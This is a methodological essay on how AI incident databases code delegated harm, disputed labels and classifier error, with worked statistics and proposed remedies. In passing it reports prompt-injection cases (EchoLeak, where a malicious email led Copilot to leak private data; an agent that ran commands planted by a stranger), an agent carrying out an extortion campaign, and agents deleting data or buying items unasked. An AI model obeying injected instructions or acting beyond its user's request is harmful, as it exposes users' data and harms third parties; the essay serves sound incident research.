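Kumar and colleagues also match each record to the OWASP Agentic Top 10, a list of security risks for agents, and this is where delegated harm is easiest to misread. Under their matching rules, "Rogue Agents" covers both agents that behave harmfully outside their authorised scope and "adversary-operated agent use". The extortionist's agent, which mostly did what its user wanted, would therefore share a category with agents that defied their users. A researcher counting rogue agents should check each record's trigger first to separate the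 two.

One record in the registry is probably about the Cline case. According to its summary, somebody used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised package. The curator coded it as "agent acted" and "responsible disclosure", with realized harm. The "agent acted" role makes sense for the weakness the researcher reported, since Cline's agent would run commands planted by a stranger. It fits the harm less well, because Cline had removed the agent eight days before the package appeared. Because the record is coded as "responsible disclosure", anyone searching only for attacks in the wild would miss it.

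Kumar and colleagues publish no total for misuse, and they list the trigger as "other" in 113 records. But their figures give an upper limit on observed cases of delegated harm involving generative systems, which are built on models that produce text, code or images. An agent acted in 336 records of such systems, and 56 of these are recorded as surfacing "in the wild", a category that covers observed attacks, misuse and campaigns. All observed cases of delegated harm should be among those 56, or 17% of the 336. The true number is lower because the 56 also include hijacked agents.

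The same figures allow a rough comparison of the harm agents do with and without an adversary. Of the 124 agent-acted records with realized harm, 77 (62%) had no adversary. Excluding self-driving vehicles and other physical machines lowers the share to 34 of 81 (42%), so whether most of the records involve an adversary depends on whether those machines are counted.

Either share is large enough to matter for testing. Every case in InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for prompt injection, involves an attacker, so an agent could pass all of them and still delete the clinic's appointments without an attacker's involvement.

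### The 113 debatable records

The curator flagged 113 records, 23% of the catalogue, because their causal role was debatable. (The number of "other" triggers is also 113, by coincidence.) Flagging a record shows the doubt but still gives the record a role, which is more useful than moving every doubtful case to an "other" level.

Excluding the 113 disputed records leaves 315 coded as "agent acted", so the curator coded 380 − 315 = 65 of the disputed records that way and the other 48 as something else. Recoding all 113 as "agent acted" gives the upper bound, and recoding them all as something else gives the lower bound.

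| Treatment of the disputed records | Agent-acted records | Share of the 487 |
|---|---|---|
| None counts as "agent acted" | 315 | 65% |
| As the curator coded them | 315 + 65 = 380 | 78% |
| All count as "agent acted" | 315 + 113 = 428 | 88% |

The agent acted in nearly two-thirds of the records even on the lowest count, partly because the registry is designed to collect events that involve agents. The highest count is probably too high, because the flag doesn't record which other role the curator considered. If the curator was choosing between "AI as target" and "human acted on output", the record would not count as "agent acted" in either case.

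Kumar and colleagues calculate similar bounds for the share of agent-acted records that involve realized harm. As coded, the share is 124 of 380, or 33%. Without the disputed records, it is 100 of 315, or 32%. The bounds are 27% and 42%. For the lower bound, they count all the disputed records without harm as agent-acted and none of those with harm. For the upper bound, they do the opposite.

These are worst cases, since they assume that the curator's errors all depended on whether anybody was harmed. A more realistic error would be a rule about agency that was consistently too strict or too loose. The published bounds imply that between 29 and 34 of the 48 disputed records outside the agent-acted group involved harm. A loose rule that counted every disputed record as "agent acted" would therefore give a harm share of 36–37%, compared with 32% under a strict rule. This is a much smaller change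 than in the share of records where the agent acted.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the description on the registry's own site, defines realized harm as consequences suffered "because of an AI agent". The agent didn't act in 60 of the 184 records with realized harm, and in 31 of those 60 a person acted on the system's output. A reader relying on the definition could mistake all 184 for harm done by agents.

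### Why harm rises with autonomy in the registry

Among the 336 generative records in which the agent acted, realized harm is much more common at high autonomy. In the table, "field events" are records that surfaced in the wild or as safety failures. The rest are demonstrations by researchers and weaknesses reported to a developer.

| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
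|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Share with realized harm | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Share that are field events | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |
| Harm among field events | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Harm among reported weaknesses and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |

These figures don't show that autonomy makes agents more harmful, although it may. The share of records with harm closely follows the share that describe field events. Most records about assistants exist because a researcher found a weakness, and such records almost never involve harm at any level of autonomy. More than half of the records about fully autonomous systems describe something that went wrong in real use, which usually means that somebody was harmed.

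Kumar and colleagues test this by giving each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure routes as the whole catalogue. In the full catalogue, the harm shares from assistants to fully autonomous systems become 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Applying the same weighting to the 336 records gives 35%, 41%, 33% and 43%, so the gap between the lowest and highest shares shrinks from 46 percentage points to about 10. The approval-gated figure means little because it depends on two field events.

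The adjusted shares don't measure the effect of autonomy either, because the registry doesn't count agents that ran without trouble. Suppose a group of a thousand unattended agents causes one accident in a year, and a group of ten supervised agents also causes one. The unattended agents have a far lower accident rate, but the registry gains one record for each group.

The coding may also create some of the pattern. The label reflects the highest level of independence in the event, and an agent in real use may run for hours, while a demonstration can end once the point is proved. Real incidents therefore have more opportunity to reach a high level.

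Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that their high-autonomy incidents fell mostly in the later years of a collection covering 2016 to 2026. Comparing autonomy levels within the collection therefore partly means comparing old systems with new ones, and the researchers draw no conclusions about risk from the sizes of the two groups.

Someone may have intended the harm even when the AI acted fully autonomously. Of the 33 fully autonomous field events in the registry, 17 surfaced in the wild and typically involved an attacker or a malicious user, while 16 were safety failures.

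### How far to trust the labels

One curator made or settled the initial labels. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels. This is a good way to catch slips, but it can't show whether two people working separately would agree, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement rate. The bounds from the 113 flagged records cover only the doubts that somebody noticed.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues agreed almost perfectly when coding autonomy, which showed that independent coding is feasible for this kind of material. But they used only two levels, and choosing among the registry's four requires finer judgments, such as whether an approval step covered the action that mattered.

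It is also unclear how much the curator decided unaided. According to Enkrypt AI, a rule engine classifies the records and a curator then reviews them. According to the paper, rules group the triggers and match records to the OWASP list, but humans made or settled the labels. If the engine also suggested causal roles, the curator started from a proposed answer, just as the second reviewer did.

The choice of sources affects the results at least as much as the disputed labels do. One researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 generative agent-acted records. Without them, the share with realized harm rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. The counting unit also matters. Each campaign gets one record regardless of how many victims it has, so an extortionist who attacks 17 organisations counts the same as an agent that wipes one disk.

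Public sources also contain only a fraction of what happens. The Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behaviour, many of them not yet public. Even 20,000 episodes would be about 41 times the size of the registry. Many occurred in internal tests, some of which were meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm, so not all would qualify as incidents. But if even a small proportion did, they could change the balance between misuse and unrequested harm.

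Even published incidents are easy to miss. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 695 incidents by searching two databases. When they checked 280 records that the search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in their collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents.

The authors also have a commercial interest because they work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents. Anaconda (2026) announced in August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, which hosts the registry. The paper discloses the conflict and says that a correction process independent of the employer was planned but not yet running.

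A seller of such products might benefit from a catalogue that makes agents look dangerous, but the disputed records show no obvious sign of that bias. The curator chose "agent acted" for 58% of them, compared with 84% of the undisputed ones. The paper also repeatedly warns against using its counts as failure rates, which would be unusual if it were meant to promote the products. The company's interests could still affect which events the team looked for, and the labels can't show whether they did.

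### Tracing a chain of causes

The registry separates the questions about cause, but each answer is still a label chosen using public sources. Ezell and colleagues instead trace the system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors that led to an incident. System factors stay the same from one use to the next and include the scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the task. The cognitive error comes last and is the agent's visible failure. They use "cognitive error" only to sort behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

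Both groups discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed in 2025 that a malicious email could make Copilot leak private data without the user clicking anything. Kumar and colleagues code EchoLeak as an assistant-level case with no realized harm, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

Ezell and colleagues examine why the attack worked. The scaffolding failed to filter the email or block the outgoing data, which is a system factor. The attacker could place text in an inbox that Copilot read, which is a contextual factor. They offer two explanations for why Copilot then followed the hidden command. Either it didn't distinguish the command from a user's request, or it did and complied anyway. There isn't enough public information to tell which is correct. Knowing would help Microsoft choose a remedy, because better separation of emails from instructions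 might fix the first problem but not the second.

To decide between them, an investigator would need the email, the prompts passed between Copilot's components, its outputs and written reasoning, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. User prompts and retrieved web pages mainly reveal contextual factors, while change logs mainly reveal system factors. Reasoning traces and records of the agent's actions can help identify all three kinds of cause.

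This approach suits accidents and hijackings better than delegated harm. Ezell and colleagues define a cognitive error as a failure to perform the intended task, but the extortionist's agent largely did what its user intended. An analyst could still describe the case from Anthropic's point of view, as one where the model misunderstood a false cover story because its safeguards were too weak. The criminal would then appear in the chain mainly as a source of misleading text. The registry's "misuse" trigger records the criminal's part more directly, so an investigator would do well to use it alongside this approach.

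The registry also shows how little of the necessary evidence is public. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller collection drawn partly from developers' own publications, also includes many incidents with too little published material to grade them easily.

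Some of the evidence may no longer exist when anyone asks for it. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Under a 30-day limit, the logs from the probing of Canada's archives would have been deleted before anyone alerted the government, which happened more than three months after the probing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases through a user's accounts. Otherwise, evidence of misuse that a developer detects will tend to outlast evidence of accidents that nobody notices at first, and investigators will find it harder to establish what caused the accidents.

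## How much single labels change the statistics

Two coders can agree on the facts of every incident and still publish opposite trends because they label delegated harm differently. The invented figures below describe a database of three kinds of incidents: scams that people run themselves with AI as an ordinary tool, delegated harms, and AI failures that nobody wanted.

| | Year one | Year two |
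|---|---|---|
| Human-run scams | 40 | 40 |
| Delegated harms | 5 | 25 |
| AI failures | 55 | 55 |
| All records | 100 | 120 |
| Human share, if coders label delegated harm "human" | 45% | 54% |
| Human share, if coders label delegated harm "AI" | 40% | 33% |
| Share of harms that an AI carried out | 60% | 67% |

Only the number of delegated harms changed. The human share rose by 9 percentage points if coders label by who wanted the harm, but fell by 7 if they label by who carried out the steps. Both results are correct, because people wanted a growing share of the harm and AI systems carried out a growing share of it. A database with one label per record can show only one of these trends.

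A coder with no firm rule could report almost any figure in between. If the coder labeled 42% of delegated harms "human" in both years, the human share would be 42% each year, and the database would show no trend.

Labeling delegated harm "other" lowers the human share from 40% to 33% and the AI share from 55% to 46%, and raises the "other" share from 5% to 21%. The increase in "other" at least shows where the change happened, as long as coders don't also use that label for records with missing facts.

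### Bounds for disputed records

If coders know which records are in dispute, they can count them both ways. Let N be the number of records, H the number that are undisputedly "human", and D the number in dispute. The human share must then lie within these bounds:

H ÷ N ≤ human share ≤ (H + D) ÷ N

The gap between the bounds is D ÷ N, the disputed share of the database. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) derives the general version for data with missing values, and a disputed label has the same effect as a missing value. Collecting more records wouldn't narrow the gap if the same proportion stayed in dispute.

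In the invented example, the human share is 40–45% in year one and 33–54% in year two. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether the share rose. They also include cases where a coder applies different rules in the two years. If the coder applies the same rule in both years, the change is between −7 and +9 points. A database that reports trends should publish that range as well.

The same arithmetic works on the real totals of the AI Incident Database (AIID), where at least 127 of the 988 labelled records are both "AI" and "intentional". If coders moved those 127 to "human", on the grounds that a person probably wanted the result, the human share would rise from 28% to 41% (408 ÷ 988) and the AI share would drop from 71% to 58%. That 13-point change is large for a disagreement about one label, though it isn't a strict bound, because 127 is a minimum and some "human" records could move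 the other way.

### The formula for coding errors

Bounds only cover doubts that somebody has noticed. Ordinary mistakes need a different formula. Suppose everyone agrees that "human" means a person wanted the harm, and let p be the true share of such records. A classifier's sensitivity, s, is the proportion of truly human records that it labels "human". Its specificity, c, is the proportion of the remaining records that it correctly labels as something else. The human share it reports, q, is then:

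q = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

The part with s counts the human records that the classifier catches, and the part with c counts the others that it mislabels as human. Solving for the true share gives:

p = (q + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which researchers have long used for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies it for labels assigned by language models.

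Small changes in the classifier's error rates can substantially change the estimated share of incidents caused by humans. The AIID's machine labels attribute 28.4% of incidents to humans. If the classifier had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the true share would be 26%. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, it would be 43%. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's June 2026 pilot pooled its results for entity with those for intent and timing, so it provides neither rate for entity alone, and nobody can yet say which correction is closer to the truth.

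Trends are more reliable than levels if the error rates stay constant. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, shows that the reported difference between two shares then equals the true difference multiplied by s + c − 1. With the 80% and 90% rates above, a true rise of 10 points would be reported as a rise of 7. Constant errors therefore shrink a trend but don't create one, and they reverse it only if the classifier is worse than chance.

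Delegated harm is an exception to this rule. Suppose a classifier labels every delegated harm "AI" and makes no other mistakes. In the invented example, it correctly labels 40 of the 45 human records in year one, a sensitivity of 89%, but only 40 of 65 in year two, or 62%. The classifier is the same in both years, but delegated harms make up more of the records in year two. As a result, the reported human share falls from 40% to 33% while the true share rises from 45% to 54%.

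*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar problem in content moderation. If errors are concentrated in certain kinds of content, error rates measured on a convenient sample will give the wrong correction. A validation sample of incidents from before 2025 would contain hardly any agent-run crime, so it would be of little use for estimating errors in later years.

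### How many labelled records involve delegated harm

Delegated harm distorts the published figures more the more common it is. For hacking, the AIID's totals limit how many recorded cases there can be. The domain "malicious actors and misuse" has 283 labelled records, of which 193 are fraud and 84 are disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns. That leaves at most 6 for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, assuming each record's subdomain belongs to its domain. Even if all 6 were agent-run attacks, relabelling them would change the human share by only 0.6 percentage points.

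Agent-run fraud is harder to count, because it would be hidden among the 193 fraud records. The search by Wang and colleagues allows a rough estimate. They identified 309 of the AIID's 1,505 records as possible agent incidents. Across the two databases they searched, they kept 73% of the candidates and rated 35% of those as high autonomy. If the AIID is typical of the two, it contains about 79 high-autonomy agent incidents:

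309 × 0.73 × 0.35 ≈ 79

That is 5% of the database, or about 7% after allowing for incidents that the search missed. At those rates, the 988 labelled records would include roughly 50 to 75 such incidents.

Most of these are probably not delegated harm. The collection includes deleted databases, a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot and an agent that bought eggs without being asked to. The researchers left out incidents in which nothing went wrong between the agent and the people around it, which might exclude some crimes that went as planned. Perhaps between two and a few dozen of the labelled records involve delegated harm, and only the 2025 extortion and espionage campaigns are certain cases.

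So delegated harm can't yet have distorted the share of AIID incidents attributed to humans by more than a few percentage points. The 127 records labeled "AI" and "intentional" matter much more now, and many of them are probably deepfakes rather than agent-run crimes.

### What explains the tracker's rising human share

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the human and intentional shares both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Delegated harm would raise both shares if labelled "human", as in the invented example, but if labelled "AI" it would lower the human share, so it can't explain that share's rise.

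Delegated harm could have added a little to the rise in 2025, but it can't explain the earlier years. The rise began years before the agent-run campaigns of 2025, and fully autonomous incidents fell every year from 2022 to 2024, according to the tracker's separate autonomy rating.

Deepfake fraud fits much better, because fraud's share of incidents also rose in each of those years. Booth (2026), a TIME reporter, describes a steady increase in deepfake-enabled scams. Atherton calls impersonation for profit the largest and most repetitive theme in the 108 records that the AIID added between November 2025 and January 2026.

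A match in timing doesn't show how much of the rise deepfakes explain. If fraud grows as a share of all incidents, the human share changes by roughly this amount:

growth in fraud's share × (human share within fraud − human share outside it)

The term in brackets is the missing number. If the classifier labelled all 193 fraud records in the AIID "human", the human share would be 100% within fraud and 11% outside it. A 10-point increase in fraud's share of records would then raise the overall human share by about 9 points. If it labelled only half of them "human", the shares would be 50% and 23%, and the same increase in fraud would add less than 3 points. The AIID doesn't publish entity labels by subdomain, so its totals fit either case.

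The tracker's interactive chart allows a better test because it can filter incidents by domain and split them by entity and year. If the human share stops rising once fraud and generated media are removed, deepfakes explain the trend; otherwise, the trend has another cause. A researcher should also read a sample of the fraud records labelled "AI" to see how many are deepfake scams. If many are, people's deliberate use of AI to cause harm has grown faster than the tracker shows.

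### RiskNet and the effect of a forced choice

RiskNet, the collection by Zhang and colleagues, is much larger than the AIID, with 264,776 reports grouped into 54,386 incidents. Its scheme is based on the MIT taxonomy but removes "other" from all three causal axes, so each incident gets one of eight combinations, such as "human, intentional, post-deployment". An incident can have several labels for its risk domain but only one for its cause.

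Without an "other" option, an agent-run fraud has to be labelled either "human" or "AI", and nobody can later find the doubtful cases by searching for "other". This matters less in practice because the tracker's classifier allows "other" but almost never assigns it. A third option is of little use without instructions on when to choose it.

Zhang and colleagues chart the split between human and AI causes, and between intentional and unintentional harm, but don't give percentages in the text. The most common subdomains they list are lack of capability or robustness (20%), cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18%), and fraud (12%).

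Two experts labelled each of RiskNet's benchmark incidents, and a third settled their disagreements. The two reached a kappa of 0.74, which is usually considered substantial agreement, but this single figure covers the whole scheme, so agreement on entity could be lower. The experts were also correcting a language model's draft, and people who correct the same draft tend to agree more than people who label from scratch.

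A forced choice can also hide errors in the rarer label. The models that were 65–82% accurate on entity had F1 scores of only 0.28–0.54. F1 combines the share of a label's records that a model finds with how often the model is right when it uses that label. The paper doesn't state how F1 was averaged across labels, but if both labels counted equally, the low scores suggest the models did well on the common label and badly on the rare one.

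The model that labelled the full collection identified the entity correctly in 80% of the test incidents. At that rate, it would have mislabelled about 10,700 of the 54,386 incidents in the collection. Some of these errors would cancel out, but the rest would be consistent mistakes, and a larger sample reduces only chance variation.

### Counting units, news selection and growth in use

Recoding changes the labels on a fixed set of records. Three other problems affect the statistics even if every label is right: reporting, growth in AI use, and the fact that one record can describe a single harm or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues address all three, and treat the first two as reasons why raw incident counts don't show whether AI is becoming more harmful.

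They had a language model find AIID records that matched a narrowly defined harm and estimate how many separate harms each record described.

| Harm | Matching records, 2024 | Harms in them | Matching records, 2025 | Harms in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the US who lost money to deepfake investment scams | 13 | 13–1,101 | 21 | 23–970,166 |
| Chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2 | 2 | 12 | 10,014–110,025 |

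The number of scam records rose by about 60%, while the upper estimate of victims rose almost 900-fold. Most of the increase in the chatbot figures came from two records that summarised a general pattern. A category's share of records can therefore be very different from its share of victims. If each delegated harm in year two of the invented example had 17 victims, as the extortion campaign did, and every other record had one, delegated harm would account for 21% of the records but 82% of the victims.

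Software that groups news reports into incidents also adds errors. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on reports about 351 known incidents, and it produced 476 groups. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up published a week later can become a separate incident. An event that stays in the news for months may count several times, and an agent's attack on a government is more likely to stay in the news than a small fraud.

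News selection determines which events become records. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, keep a record and report it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and decide that it meets their definition. Small differences at each stage multiply, so an event with an 80% chance of passing each stage has a 26% chance of reaching the database, while one with a 60% chance at each has less than a 5% chance.

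Deliberate harm is especially likely to go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues cite about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints mentioning AI that the FBI received in 2025, compared with 21 matching records in the AIID. Even the complaints are incomplete, since older surveys suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to an official body or a consumer bureau.

A few people's habits can also change the mix of incidents in a database, as one editor's searches of the Kosovo press did. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the AIID's submissions. Cyberattacks make up 18% of RiskNet but at most 0.6% of the AIID's labelled records. The choice of sources probably also explains part of this difference, and different classifiers could explain some of it too.

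Growth in use can increase the number of incidents even when each use becomes safer. Mengesha and colleagues compare crash reports for self-driving vehicles in the US with the distance driven. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance more than tripled, so reports per million miles fell from over nine to about five and a half.

They couldn't do the same for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake investment scams, and rated both "unclassifiable". Attackers don't report how often they try, and nobody records most of the failures. This is a serious gap for studying delegated harm. If ten times as many criminals used agents in year two of the invented example, the fivefold rise in delegated harms would mean half as many per criminal, but no incident database could show that decline.

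Shares are also misleading when the total number of incidents is growing. According to Booth, the number of incidents reported in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, reaching 2.25 times its starting level. A category whose share halved would still have grown by about an eighth. The falling share of incidents due to unreliable systems is therefore no evidence that such failures became rarer. The OECD similarly notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention even though they have fallen as a share of all AI news.

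### The case for single labels

With single labels, the shares add up to 100%, so the chart is easy to read. Every record has a value, which makes it simple to compare years. It is also easy to measure how often two coders agree by counting exact matches. The tracker's pilot, which required one category per taxonomy, could measure agreement on cause this way.

Comparability is the best of these arguments, because each revision of the categories makes old and new records harder to compare. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether categories can cover everything without overlapping or becoming too coarse to be useful. A coarse label that stays the same for ten years may be more useful for statistics than a detailed one that changes every year.

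Keeping single labels didn't keep the AIID's figures comparable, since the human share moved by about 15 points after a relabelling. Adding fields for who wanted a harm and who carried it out doesn't have to break the series, because readers can still work out the old label from those fields under whichever rule they choose. They can't recover those two facts from the label "AI".

Allowing multiple labels needn't reduce agreement if the definitions are clear. Wang and colleagues let coders assign each incident as many of 12 failure types as the evidence supported. When two people coded incidents separately, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the types. Identifying failure types is a different task from deciding who caused an incident, however.

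Manski sees no good reason to believe that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, and he criticises researchers who replace a useful question with one they can answer precisely. That criticism fits the entity label fairly well, because the label produces a precise percentage, but readers who want to know about misuse or autonomy have to guess what that percentage means.

### Comparing the remedies

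| Remedy | What coders record for a delegated harm | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple labels | Both "human" and "AI" | Doesn't show who did what |
| Separate axes | A person wanted it; an agent carried out the steps | Needs evidence for every field |
| Relevance scores | A high score for "human" and for "AI" | People use scales differently |
| Dispute flags | One label and a mark that it is debatable | Misses errors that nobody notices |
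| Published bounds | One label, with totals counted both ways | Can be too wide to show a trend |

**Multiple labels** are easy to add. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how people responded to incidents, lets a language model assign up to five labels per record. In the invented example, the human share would rise from 45% to 54% and the AI share from 60% to 67%. The two shares add up to 105% before the rise and 121% after it, and the excess over 100% equals the share of delegated harm. In real data, the excess could also include accidents, because coders might choose both labels when a careless user and a faulty agent each played a part.

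Separate axes avoid that confusion by recording who wanted the harm separately from who carried it out. The registry by Kumar and colleagues comes close to this, with fields for trigger and causal role. An autonomy field also helps to separate agents from deepfakes. The OECD's monitor rates a Brazilian scam that used fake adverts of the actress Fernanda Montenegro as "no-action autonomy", which would keep it out of any count of agent-run fraud. News reports often reveal what an agent did but not what its user asked for, so separate axes leave more blanks, though these are still more honest than guesses.

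**Relevance scores**, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative proposes for later work, keep more detail than a yes-or-no label but give coders more to disagree about. In the initiative's pilot, two reviewers who rated the severity of harm on a scale reached a kappa of only 0.31. Anyone counting delegated harms would also have to choose a cut-off, and the trend would depend on that choice. Scores are probably better for finding cases to read than for publishing totals.

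**Dispute flags** take the least work. A curator marks each doubtful record, and simple arithmetic then gives the bounds, as it does for the registry's causal roles. Flags work well only if curators use them consistently. A curator who becomes more careful in year two will flag more records and widen that year's bounds, even if the incidents are no harder to classify.

One objection to publishing bounds is that they can be too wide to be useful. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran played down a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1977 for this reason, after helping to propose it in 1954. Manski replies that wide bounds show how little the data can establish without further assumptions. For incident databases, Manski has the better argument, because a wide range lets readers see uncertainty that a single percentage would hide, even if some ignore the range.

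Separate axes are the best of the five remedies for delegated harm, because only they record both who wanted the harm and who carried it out. Databases should also use flags and bounds for cases where coders can't fill in a field with confidence. They could keep their single labels as a summary.

These remedies still leave ordinary classifier errors, so databases also need a sample that people have labelled from scratch. The Rogan–Gladen correction isn't always the best way to use that sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is weak, because s + c − 1 is then close to zero. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, a one-point change in the reported share would move the corrected share by ten points.

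Chen and colleagues find that a simpler method is generally more precise. It takes the share of incidents the machine gives a certain label in the whole database and adds the average difference between human and machine labels in the checked sample. Suppose the machine labels 28% of incidents "human", both in the whole database and in a random sample. If people label 36% of that sample "human", the method adds the 8-point difference, and the corrected share is 36%.

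Each year needs its own sample because the mix of incidents changes. Researchers would learn little about agents from a purely random sample. If delegated harm makes up 1% of records, 200 random records would contain about two cases. Researchers should therefore check extra records tagged as involving agents, and give those records less weight when they calculate the overall share.
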